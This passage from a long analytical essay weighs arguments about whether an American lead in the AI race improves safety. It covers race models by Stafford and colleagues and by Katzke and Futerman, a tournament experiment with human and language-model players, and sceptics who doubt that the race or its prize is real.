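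The dispute supports the first premise, since the Pentagon quickly found another supplier. It also shows a limit to the fourth. A frontier company can refuse a customer, but its competitors can still sell to that customer, which may be the government whose lead the company is helping to protect. Anthropic may still have had some influence, because OpenAI felt the need to say it had secured similar protections. How far those protections restrict the Pentagon depends on the contract's wording and on what the law already allows.

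The case also shows that the argument for a careful company leading is separate from the argument for democracies leading. Anthropic wants democracies to lead because it expects them to use AI with more restraint than the Chinese Communist Party would. If a democratic government punishes a company for insisting on restraint, a longer American lead improves safety less than Anthropic hopes.

### The same argument from the other side

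The Chinese government also describes AI as a contest. The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017 described AI as a new focus of international competition and set the goal of making China a leading world centre of AI innovation by 2030. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, the government presented itself as a defender of shared access, opposing exclusive blocs and technological monopolies that keep other countries from developing AI. It also said that developers should keep AI under human control. Like the US Action Plan, these are public positions and give little evidence of how a government would use a lead.

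Chinese officials could nevertheless apply all four premises to themselves. They can point to an American plan that seeks global dominance and to American controls that aim to keep China behind. If they believe an AI built under Chinese rules would be safer for China, they have the same reason to hurry as American officials. Tan's saviour premium would then apply to both sides. The stay-ahead argument would reduce risk only if the more careful side acted on it, and each side can sincerely believe it is the more careful one.

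*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* helps to create the hostile world it claims to describe, because a government that treats AI as a matter of national survival will take extraordinary measures, and its rival will do the same. This worry is reasonable, but it does not prove that the threat is imaginary, since China was pursuing leadership in AI seven years before Aschenbrenner wrote.

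### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the main reasons for racing but argue that the same reasons make a race too dangerous. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. They derive three dangers from these assumptions.

The first risk is war, because a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Secrecy would not solve the problem. If it failed, the rival could keep pace by stealing the work, and if it held, the rival would have more reason to use force. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

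The second danger is losing control of the system. A decisive advantage requires very rapid improvement, because gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. Rapid improvement also leaves developers the least time to check that the system is safe, and a system that could defeat any army could do the most damage if they lost control of it.

The third danger applies even if the technology works as intended. Whoever controlled a superintelligence would have overwhelming power at home as well as abroad. They might no longer need to answer to voters, courts or the legislature, so winning a race meant to save democracy could end democracy in the winning country.

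The point about rapid improvement is the most damaging to the stay-ahead argument. Aschenbrenner wants the leader to be able to pause during an intelligence explosion, when he also thinks a few months could decide the contest. A pause would therefore be most useful when it would most endanger the lead. He proposes a lead of about two years to solve this, but the United States is far short of that.

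Katzke and Futerman also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a description of this contest. They describe it instead as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. The table uses their numbers to show one state's payoff. (It reverses the two unequal payoffs in their own table, which as printed would make holding back the better choice in every case and so contradict their description.)

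| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The state holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **The state races** | 2 | 1 |

If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, the state expects a payoff of 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing. Holding back is better when *q* exceeds one-ninth, about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

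That low threshold depends on the 0 in the top right of the table, the payoff for holding back while the rival races. On Katzke and Futerman's own assumptions, being at a rival's mercy is among the worst things that can happen to a state. If the 0 becomes −50, the state must be about 86 percent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. They could answer that an all-out race is nearly as bad as defeat. If the payoff when both sides race also changes, from 1 to −45, the threshold falls to about 38 percent. So an agreement needs much better inspection if losing the race is far worse than the race itself.

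They also give an example of why a state might refuse to stop alone. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally disastrous. A state that cares only about its survival would go ahead, unless an agreement reduced the chance of China building it to below 10 percent. In this example, defenders of the American lead are right that stopping alone would be a mistake, but that gives them no reason to reject an agreement that both sides can check.

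Whether such an agreement is possible depends largely on verification. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites could see, and that inspectors could distinguish it from ordinary commercial AI. The second claim is doubtful because frontier companies sell general-purpose models to the public and use the same kinds of chips to train them and to serve customers, so an inspector might not find a separate project to inspect. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that developers might learn to spread training across many sites or use fewer chips, either of which would make cheating harder to detect.

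Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Even Sacks said before Trump's visit to China that the US and China could find some room for cooperation, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*.

### What it would mean to spend a lead on safety

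Because Anthropic's nearest rival is OpenAI, the United States can use its national lead to allow more time for safety only if the leading American companies slow down together, through a law or an agreement. Amodei recognised this problem when he called in September 2026 for the industry to pace frontier development, but the Action Plan's opposition to regulation makes a law less likely.

A single company can still give up a lead over its closest competitors for the sake of safety, and Anthropic says it once did. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers after the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk. This fits the third premise, since the company gave up early revenue while it was ahead. But the account is Anthropic's own, the company was small and new to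 the market, and the delay alone is not evidence of how much safer later models became.

Better evidence would connect a delay to a specific safety problem. A developer would have to show that it had a model ready, name the problem that made it wait, and let outsiders check whether it had solved the problem before release. Otherwise a company that was short of chips or still improving its product could describe an ordinary delay as caution. Data on the share of compute used for safety research would also help, particularly if that share rose as the company's lead grew.

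Goals that a company sets in advance make such a check easier. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists Anthropic's goals for preventing theft of its models, stopping dangerous uses and keeping the models from causing harm on their own. If Anthropic missed one of these goals while it had a more capable model ready, its decision would show whether it was using its lead for safety. Postponing the model would mean giving up some of that lead to meet the goal, while going ahead would mean the lead had brought no safety benefit on that occasion.

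The same test applies to the government. Tighter chip controls give American developers more time, and a government that wanted that time used for safety would require more safety work from them as their lead grew. BIS justified the November rule on grounds of national security and American leadership in technology, and did not require American companies to use the extra months for safety.

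## The case that whoever falls behind takes the greater risks

The third position in the debate is that a longer lead can make a race more dangerous, because a competitor that is behind but still able to win has the strongest reason to take risks. Defenders of the American lead want to lengthen it because they expect the opposite. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) compares the competition to the end of a running race. Runners who are neck and neck are unlikely to cut a corner if the judges might catch them, and runners who are far behind give up. A runner who is slightly behind can still win, but only by cheating.

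### Deploying early or waiting

In Stafford and colleagues' model, two states race to deploy a technology that would give the winner a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. Each period, both states choose whether to wait or deploy. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version its knowledge allows or a weaker version that it understands better.

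An attempt to deploy may win the race, cause a disaster that hurts both states, or do neither, in which case the race continues. More powerful versions are more likely to end the race. The chance of disaster depends on how well a state understands what it is deploying. Disaster is most likely when a state deploys at the limit of its knowledge and less likely when it stays one level below that limit. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster. A state at level 2 can therefore deploy level 1 technology more safely than a state at level 1 can.

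The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −*e*, and a disaster gives both states −1. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, *e* is enmity. Because *e* is always below 1, both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster. Stafford and colleagues illustrate low and high enmity by suggesting that Britain would be unlikely to give up safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, but Russia might.

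### When a laggard gambles

In a simplified version of the model, a laggard has only one attempt at deployment and is sure to lose unless it deploys now. Let *δ* be the chance that the attempt causes a disaster, and *p* the chance that it decides the race, whether by victory or by disaster. Waiting means losing, which is worth −*e*. The attempt is worth −*δ* − (1 − *p*)*e*, because victory is worth 0, disaster is worth −1, and an attempt that settles nothing still leaves the laggard to lose. The laggard therefore does better by deploying when *δ* is less than *pe*.

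If *δ* is 0.10 and *p* is 0.30, the attempt has a 20 percent chance of victory, a 10 percent chance of disaster and a 70 percent chance of changing nothing. The laggard makes the attempt once enmity exceeds one third. At an enmity of 0.5, waiting is worth −0.5 and the attempt −0.45. At 0.2, waiting is worth −0.2 and the attempt −0.24, so the laggard accepts defeat.

The formula also implies that a desperate laggard is dangerous only if it is also capable, and that one too far behind will give up. If a laggard's technology is so poor that an attempt has a 2 percent chance of victory and still a 10 percent chance of disaster, *p* is 0.12 and the gamble is worthwhile only if enmity exceeds 0.83. If it has no chance of victory, *p* equals *δ* and gambling never makes sense, because losing is better than a disaster.

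A state that has caught up has less reason to gamble. If neither state deploys early, each has an even chance of winning, so waiting is worth −*e*/2 instead of the −*e* it is worth to a state that is behind. The state that has caught up therefore has half as much to gain from deploying early, and if it does, it can use the weaker version at a lower risk.

### When a gap is riskier than a close race

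In the full model, states can try repeatedly and may learn more between attempts. Stafford and colleagues find that the danger depends mainly on enmity multiplied by the laggard's prospects, which they measure by the chance that one attempt with level 1 technology decides the race. If this product is low, nobody deploys before mastering the technology, and there is no risk. If it is in a middle range, tied states deploy the weaker version early but a laggard holds back, so a close race is riskier than one with a gap. If it is high, the laggard deploys at the limit of its knowledge, and a race with a gap is riskier than a close one.

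The table shows the model's solution for one set of numbers, mostly taken from an illustration by Stafford and colleagues. A state that deploys at the limit of its knowledge runs an 11 percent risk of disaster, and a state that deploys one level below its limit runs a 1 percent risk. Each state has a 1 percent chance per period of learning more. An attempt with level 1 technology has a 14 percent chance of deciding the race, and an attempt with level 2 has a 25 percent chance.

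| Enmity | Chance of eventual disaster if the states are level | Chance of eventual disaster if one is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 6.8% | 6.7% |
| 0.9 | 6.8% | 41% |

With these numbers, a close race in the middle range is only very slightly riskier than a race with a gap. The danger from a laggard that gambles is far larger. That danger appears suddenly at an enmity of about 0.79, when the laggard switches from waiting to deploying. Each attempt has an 11 percent chance of disaster and only a 3 percent chance of victory, and the laggard keeps trying until the race ends. It accepts those odds because it regards losing as nearly as bad as a disaster. A government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might see defeat that way, but a company that expected to come second in a market probably would not.

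A reckless laggard can make the leader reckless too. If both states deploy in the same period, the more powerful version takes effect first, so the leader can prevent its rival from causing a disaster by winning first. In some cases, the leader therefore deploys its most powerful version before it is ready. Tan's saviour premium has the same effect, but here the leader may be right that its rival is more dangerous.

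Stafford and colleagues get similar results when a disaster hurts only the state that caused it, and when no level of knowledge is completely safe. A race among three states can be safer with two leaders and one laggard than with a single leader or a three-way tie, if enmity and the laggard's prospects are moderate. But all these versions assume that a laggard's chance of ending the race does not depend on how far ahead the leader is. If a leader could shut its rival out by getting far enough ahead, Stafford and colleagues would expect the most corner-cutting just before that point. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is preliminary and does not test the model against real races.

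### Why a longer lead always helps in the earlier model

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead never adds risk. The team with the highest score is certain to win, so a trailing team cannot win by luck. In Stafford and colleagues' model, any attempt by a capable laggard might succeed, so being ahead does not by itself rule out a gamble by the laggard.

The models also differ in who can cause a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can, so a trailing team that cuts corners harms nobody if it loses. In Stafford and colleagues' model, each attempt adds its own danger, even if it fails to win.

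Which assumption is better depends on the technology. If only the world's most advanced system could cause a catastrophe, a laggard would matter mainly because it put pressure on the leader. But if a system some months behind could also help people attack computer networks or make biological weapons, the laggard would itself be a danger.

In one variant considered in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a second firm whose technology is near the frontier adds almost as much risk as the leader. In another, the danger depends on the greatest scale of technology any firm has reached, and it persists even after every firm has stopped. In that case, a laggard that only catches up adds no danger, but it may have less reason to stop than it would have had before the danger existed.

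Suppose firms discount the future by 5 percent a year and face a 5 percent yearly chance of collapse, and another step would add one percentage point to that chance. In the second variant, they stop when the step would raise their profits by less than 1/(5 + 5), or 10 percent. If the yearly chance of collapse is 15 percent instead, they stop only when the gain falls below 1/(5 + 15), or 5 percent. Firms continue for longer when the existing danger is greater, because stopping would not remove it. This assumes that nobody can undo the danger. If firms could reduce it by withdrawing a system, they would have more reason to stop.

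### Changing the laggard's choice

Stafford and colleagues suggest that other countries could make a race safer by helping a capable laggard to catch up, or by helping the leader to get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They are wary of both, and think it may be better to reduce enmity through institutions that build trust. In their model, lower enmity never raises the risk, whereas changing the gap between leader and laggard can raise or lower it.

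This partly supports the argument for staying ahead, since a very long lead is often the safest outcome. But a leader with a short lead may have to pass through the most dangerous range to extend it. The model does not measure gaps in months, so it cannot show whether China's lag of six to nine months falls within that range. Leaks of the leader's technology could also bring a distant competitor into the race by making it capable enough for a gamble to be worthwhile.

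Competitors may also take fewer risks when they know where they stand. In *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) note that a competitor that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. One that learns it is far behind may stop competing, which lowers the risk. Gan notes that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. These findings count against Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that ignorance is safest. Public test scores may discourage a competitor that is far behind, even if they alarm a leader whose rival is close.

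Safety research can raise the risk of disaster by making a gamble more attractive, an effect Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. In their example, with an enmity of 0.3, the laggard can hold back when deploying at the limit of a state's knowledge carries a risk of between 17 and 20 percent. Below 17 percent, both states always deploy their most powerful version. Reducing the risk of each such deployment from 18 to 16 percent therefore raises the overall chance of disaster from about 9 to about 17 percent. Further reductions make the race safer again. Risk compensation is less of a problem between bitter enemies, who may already be willing to deploy their riskiest technology.

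A leader could instead offer the laggard something in return for staying out. *The IAEA Solution* is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and inspects how they use it. The paper models a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. Rivals can sometimes keep such a pact without anyone to enforce it. But if the rewards for coming first are high, whether they can avoid a race depends on how far apart they are.

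### Evidence from contests

The oldest evidence for this position comes from research on tournaments. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews experiments going back to 1987. People in these contests often took greater risks when they had little chance of winning, when taking risks improved their position relative to others, or when more of the reward went to the winner. A capable developer that has fallen behind in a race for a decisive advantage may face all three conditions. But the results varied with the rules of the contest and with the players' current standing, gender, and previous wins or losses.

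An ice hockey team that is one goal down with a minute left often replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. If the other team scores into the empty net, the losing team is hardly worse off, because it was about to lose anyway. But a state or company that risks a catastrophe could end up much worse off than if it had lost. Sporting contests are therefore good evidence that people gamble when they are behind and have little more to lose, but weaker evidence that they would do so when failure would be a disaster.

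### An experiment with an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han designed a game that is closer to the AI race. They paired people recruited online and asked each to act as a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

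The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. Players also earned a few points each round, always more for unsafe development than for safe development. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

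In a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, two players who were always safe would expect 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe would each expect 61 points if the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 if it was 60 percent and 7 if it was 90 percent. Even so, players chose unsafe development about 56 percent of the time in both the 60 percent and 90 percent groups, compared with 64 percent in the 10 percent group.

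Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected unsafe choices to depend on each person's appetite for risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles. The claim in the paper's title comes from exploratory analyses they ran after these null results.

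The clearest pattern in those analyses is that an unsafe choice by a rival made a player more likely to choose unsafe development in the next round. The logistic regression coefficient was about 0.6, which would raise a 50 percent chance of an unsafe choice to about 65 percent.

The evidence on race position is weaker. When both players had been safe in the previous round, a player who was further ahead was less likely to be unsafe. This effect was statistically significant when the analysis controlled for each player's first choice (*p* = 0.048), but not without that control (*p* = 0.113). It also varied with what the players had done in the previous round. The table adds up the coefficients from the analysis with the control. A negative number means players were more likely to be unsafe when they were behind.

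| Choices in the previous round | Effect of being one step further ahead |
|---|---|
| Both players safe | −0.30 |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −0.08 |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +0.17 |
| Both players unsafe | +0.21 |

Falling behind was therefore associated with more unsafe choices only among players who had just been safe, and the estimate is close to zero if the rival had just been unsafe. Among players who had just been unsafe, those further ahead were more likely to be unsafe again. The difference between these two groups is better supported (*p* = 0.011) than the effect in the first row. When Fernández Domingos and Han estimated a single effect for all situations, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe choices, but not significantly.

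Winners were also less safe than losers on average, but this does not contradict the title. The rules guaranteed it, because the only way to finish ahead was to choose unsafe development more often than the rival. The same rule makes it hard to measure how people respond to falling behind. Risk-prone people tend to end up in front, which could hide a tendency for others to take more risks when they are losing.

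The game also differs from the race that Stafford and colleagues describe. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, and a player who lost the race faced no setback at all. Someone who expected to lose could therefore choose unsafe development for the extra points each round, even with no hope of catching up. A better test would give randomly chosen players a head start and make a setback hurt both players. The experiment is good evidence that people copy a rival's unsafe choices, but only tentative evidence that falling behind makes them reckless.

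### Language models as players

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, August 2026) used language models as players in the same game. In two-player races, the models differed far more than a general rule about competition would suggest. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 56 percent for people.

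Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. When the instructions didn't describe the executive it was playing, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was in front or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when it was last. This fits the claim that falling behind encourages risk. But when the instructions described an executive with a strong appetite for risk, it was unsafe more often in front (63 percent) than in last place (50 percent). Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano, which, without a description of the executive, was unsafe about 84 percent of the time in front and 87 percent in last place.

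Some models may be unable to work out that they are behind. Pham and colleagues tested how well a small Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. They did not report the same full test for the seven models in the main two-player comparison, some of which are much more capable. Without those results, it is unclear whether a model that takes more risks in last place is responding to its position or only to the wording of its instructions.

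## The case that the race is overstated

A competitor that is behind takes big risks only if it thinks the prize is worth having and a rival is about to take it. Sceptics doubt that AI offers any such prize, and some doubt that the United States and China are competing for the same thing. They still think AI is important. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare it with electricity and the internet.

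### What China is competing for

Chan (2026) writes in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Beijing wants to use AI throughout the economy and is not aiming at AGI. He describes Chinese companies as running several races of their own. They work hard to make their models cheap to run, for example by activating only part of the model for each piece of text. They also compete for users. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, describes African developers as choosing models for practical reasons of cost, access and control. Chinese companies are also building AI into machines. The robot maker Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

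Chinese government plans fit this description. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The only commitment on general AI in the five-year plan of March 2026 is to "explore development paths" for it. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state attempt at AGI would require.

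But some of this difference comes from a shortage of chips and money. Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chan says Chinese companies turned to efficiency to keep pace with American ones, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about reaching AGI. If they had more chips, they might well use them to chase the frontier. Different goals can also lead to the same dangers. Chinese developers are making their models better at coding and at long, multi-step tasks, and these skills are useful to both ordinary customers and hackers. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became good at breaking into software even though China has no visible national project to build AGI.

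American goals vary too. David Sacks has defined winning as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's, and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. By Sacks's definition, the two countries are in the same race after all, but it is a race for customers, and the runner-up can still do well. The evidence about China's goals is therefore a good argument against the claim that Beijing is running a Manhattan Project for AGI, but it does little to address an American company's worries about DeepSeek.

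### Whether a lead would last

The race to develop electricity gave no country a lasting advantage. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* notes that Thomas Edison got rich, but that the balance of power between countries did not change and every developed country now has electricity.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain why AI might follow the same course. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and the much slower process of people and organisations learning to use those products. They had earlier listed about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether an offender will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, largely because simple models are easier to check. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

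In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan compared AI to the electrification of factories. Factory owners first tried replacing steam power with electric power and changing nothing else, which did not work. The large gains came after they had rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line, which took 40 years. He thinks the equivalent stage has not really begun for AI, even in software engineering. If he is right, a half-year lead in inventing methods is worth little economically, because a rival will have copied the methods long before either country has reorganised its industries around them.

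Competitors can also reproduce methods that a developer keeps secret. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) give the example of o1, OpenAI's first model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its techniques secret when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rivals too. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have held leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, where an advantage depends on factories and manufacturing skill. AI developers need those chips, so the American advantage in compute could last longer than any advantage in ideas.

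Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could win the race permanently only by using its lead to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research or threaten it with annihilation. Aschenbrenner's example of the Gulf War fits this argument, since the coalition had to fight for its technology to be decisive. A country that doesn't use its lead in this way will probably lose it, as the United States lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb. But a rival cannot be sure that the leader will hold back, so it still has a reason to fear falling behind.

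The argument about slow adoption is also weaker for attacks than for ordinary business. Most of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe slow down careful users, such as a hospital that may need years to test an AI system, retrain its staff and satisfy regulators. A spy agency or criminal gang with a working exploit needs little more than a target to use it. The obstacles therefore cast more doubt on a sudden economic victory than on the claim that a few months' lead in cyberattack could do serious damage.

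### How talk of a race feeds it

Some sceptics think the language of racing is dangerous. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of describing AI as a race from the risks of an actual race, and warned about corner-cutting. They did not claim that the rivalry was imaginary. Research groups were already competing for scarce talent, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

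Arbel and Tokson explain the mechanism as a security dilemma, in which one country acts to defend itself, its rival sees a threat and responds, and both end up less secure. Talk of a race encourages each side to see the other's investments as threats.

American companies have had reasons to encourage talk of a race. According to Transformer, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models warned that it would let China take the lead. After DeepSeek's release in January 2025, Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment"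 (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*). Many Americans had taken the Soviet satellite's launch in 1957 as proof that their country was falling behind.

There is less evidence that this talk changed China's behaviour, though one remark suggests it may have. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan in 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards.

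The effect of American actions is easier to see. Chan says restrictions on chips and chipmaking tools under both Trump and Biden led Beijing to prioritize self-sufficiency. Chinese chips made up nearly 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, while Nvidia alone had held at least 90 percent before 2023. A commentary from the Harvard Kennedy School describes an acute "sense of urgency" in China as a side effect of the controls. But the controls also slowed Chinese developers, so their effect on the race was mixed. American alarm began as a response to China's 2017 plan. The rhetoric probably made an existing rivalry worse, mainly by helping to justify policies that each side saw as hostile.

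### Why no lead seems large enough

Qian argues that a longer American lead in AI does not calm fear of China, because Americans keep finding other Chinese advantages to worry about. She examines six of them: three inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), plus commercial success, the use of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy. She thinks people often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities.

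China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which leads some people to expect that it will win the AI race. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, that China has less of it per person than the United States, and that a data centre without advanced chips and memory cannot turn power into useful computing. Cheap electricity helps Chinese companies run less efficient chips but does not replace the chips they lack.

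Others take the electricity gap more seriously. Chan calls energy a growing bottleneck for American data centres and notes that China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. Arbel and Tokson also expect power to be one of the final limits on AI. Both views may be right for different periods. As long as chips are China's main shortage, extra power would not let it overtake the United States during an American slowdown of several months. A slowdown of several years would give China time to make more chips, and its electricity would then matter more.

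Qian's figures suggest that most Chinese-born AI researchers in the United States stay there. Of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. People of Chinese origin made up 35.7 percent of top AI researchers in the United States that year. The worry that the United States is losing talent to China rests partly on a few famous researchers who returned, such as Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. Leading Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do and have too little compute for researchers to try many new ideas.

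These figures are good evidence against a general exodus, but they leave out researchers who train in China and never leave. Qian also notes that DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. She counts this as a weakness, but rivals might equally see it as a strength, since DeepSeek stays within months of the frontier with so few people. Still, she is asking whether talent would shift fast enough to matter during a slowdown, and these figures contain no evidence that it would.

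Qian concludes that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down. She relies on public arguments and conversations in Washington rather than a survey of officials, so it is hard to say how common this thinking is. Officials could show she is wrong by naming in advance the lead at which they would accept a slower pace.

### Whether the market punishes unsafe products

Competition can reward safety, because a company whose product fails may lose customers, pay more for insurance, and owe damages. Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be good business. They think market forces will often give companies enough reason to prevent accidents, with regulation covering the cases where they don't. Arbel and Tokson think that without a government determined to win a race, developers would spend more time on testing, if only to avoid liability.

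Organisations have long continued to use simple statistical models in high-stakes work, which is some evidence for this view because it suggests that they hold back from tools they cannot check. But regulators enforce much of that caution, so it is not all due to the market. In the United States, for example, the Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices.

Customers can also miss serious faults, and buyers who see only good test results can't reward the safer product. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, partly because it used information about whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

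Even a well-informed customer may not care about harm to strangers. Chan reports that CAISI and others found Chinese models worse than American ones at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. Developers around the world have still downloaded them in huge numbers. A company that wants a cheap customer service agent loses nothing if a criminal uses the same model to write malware. Competition can also lead companies to drop a precaution that customers find slow. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that if a person must approve every action an AI system takes, the approval usually becomes a formality or the product loses to a less safe one.

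Insurers and courts could in principle make developers pay for harm to third parties, but this works best when a victim can trace the harm to a product and the developer can afford the damages. Neither is likely if an unknown person alters an open-weight model and uses it in a large attack. The liability that Tan considered has the same limit. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a company's eventual bankruptcy is little comfort if the company also destroys civilisation. Rivalry can therefore make AI products more reliable for the people who buy them, but it gives developers much less reason to guard against mass harm.

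### Racing for a prize that may not exist

The heads of the leading companies talk as if the race were real. Dario Amodei has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. OpenAI's suggestions to the White House for the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times. Some of this is lobbying, but American companies are spending real money on compute whatever they say about China. The historian Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one between two superpowers and one between a handful of companies. Most of the sceptics' evidence concerns the superpowers. Arbel and Tokson say that AI companies change places on the leaderboards every month. This supports their claim that leads do not last, but it also describes very intense competition.

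If developers wrongly believe that finishing first brings a large prize, the race is as dangerous as if the prize were real. Suppose that developers A and B, from the prisoner's dilemma, both think finishing second is worth 0 when it is really worth 8. Both go fast and each gets 5, though each would have got 9 if both had been careful. Correcting only A's mistake would still help, because A would then see that it does better by being careful even while B rushes (6 rather than 5). So if the sceptics are right about the prize, persuasion could reduce the danger without a treaty.

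### Faster progress in 2026

The greatest difficulty for the sceptics is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, because it could make a leader's advantage grow instead of fade. Narayanan says his framework holds "unless and until" such a break with the past occurs.

AI already seems to be speeding up research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic with access to internal information. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Critics objected that Anthropic had removed much of the data from the public report, and that its spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' abilities. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes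 METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in late 2025. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but it measured progress with Anthropic's own index.

AI could speed up AI research without starting a runaway process. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam estimated that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he warned that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and think rivals would catch up once their own systems could do the same work.

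Even without a runaway process, a difference in speed could matter. If Anthropic kept improving twice as fast as before while a rival stayed at the old pace, its lead would grow every six months by another six months of the rival's progress. The claim that leads in AI soon disappear would then no longer hold. Slow adoption would still limit how quickly the leader could turn its lead into economic power, because factories and hospitals would take just as long to reorganise. Public estimates of China's lag do not yet show a change on that scale, although they would miss models that American companies have not released.

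## Whether leading companies have relaxed their safeguards to keep up

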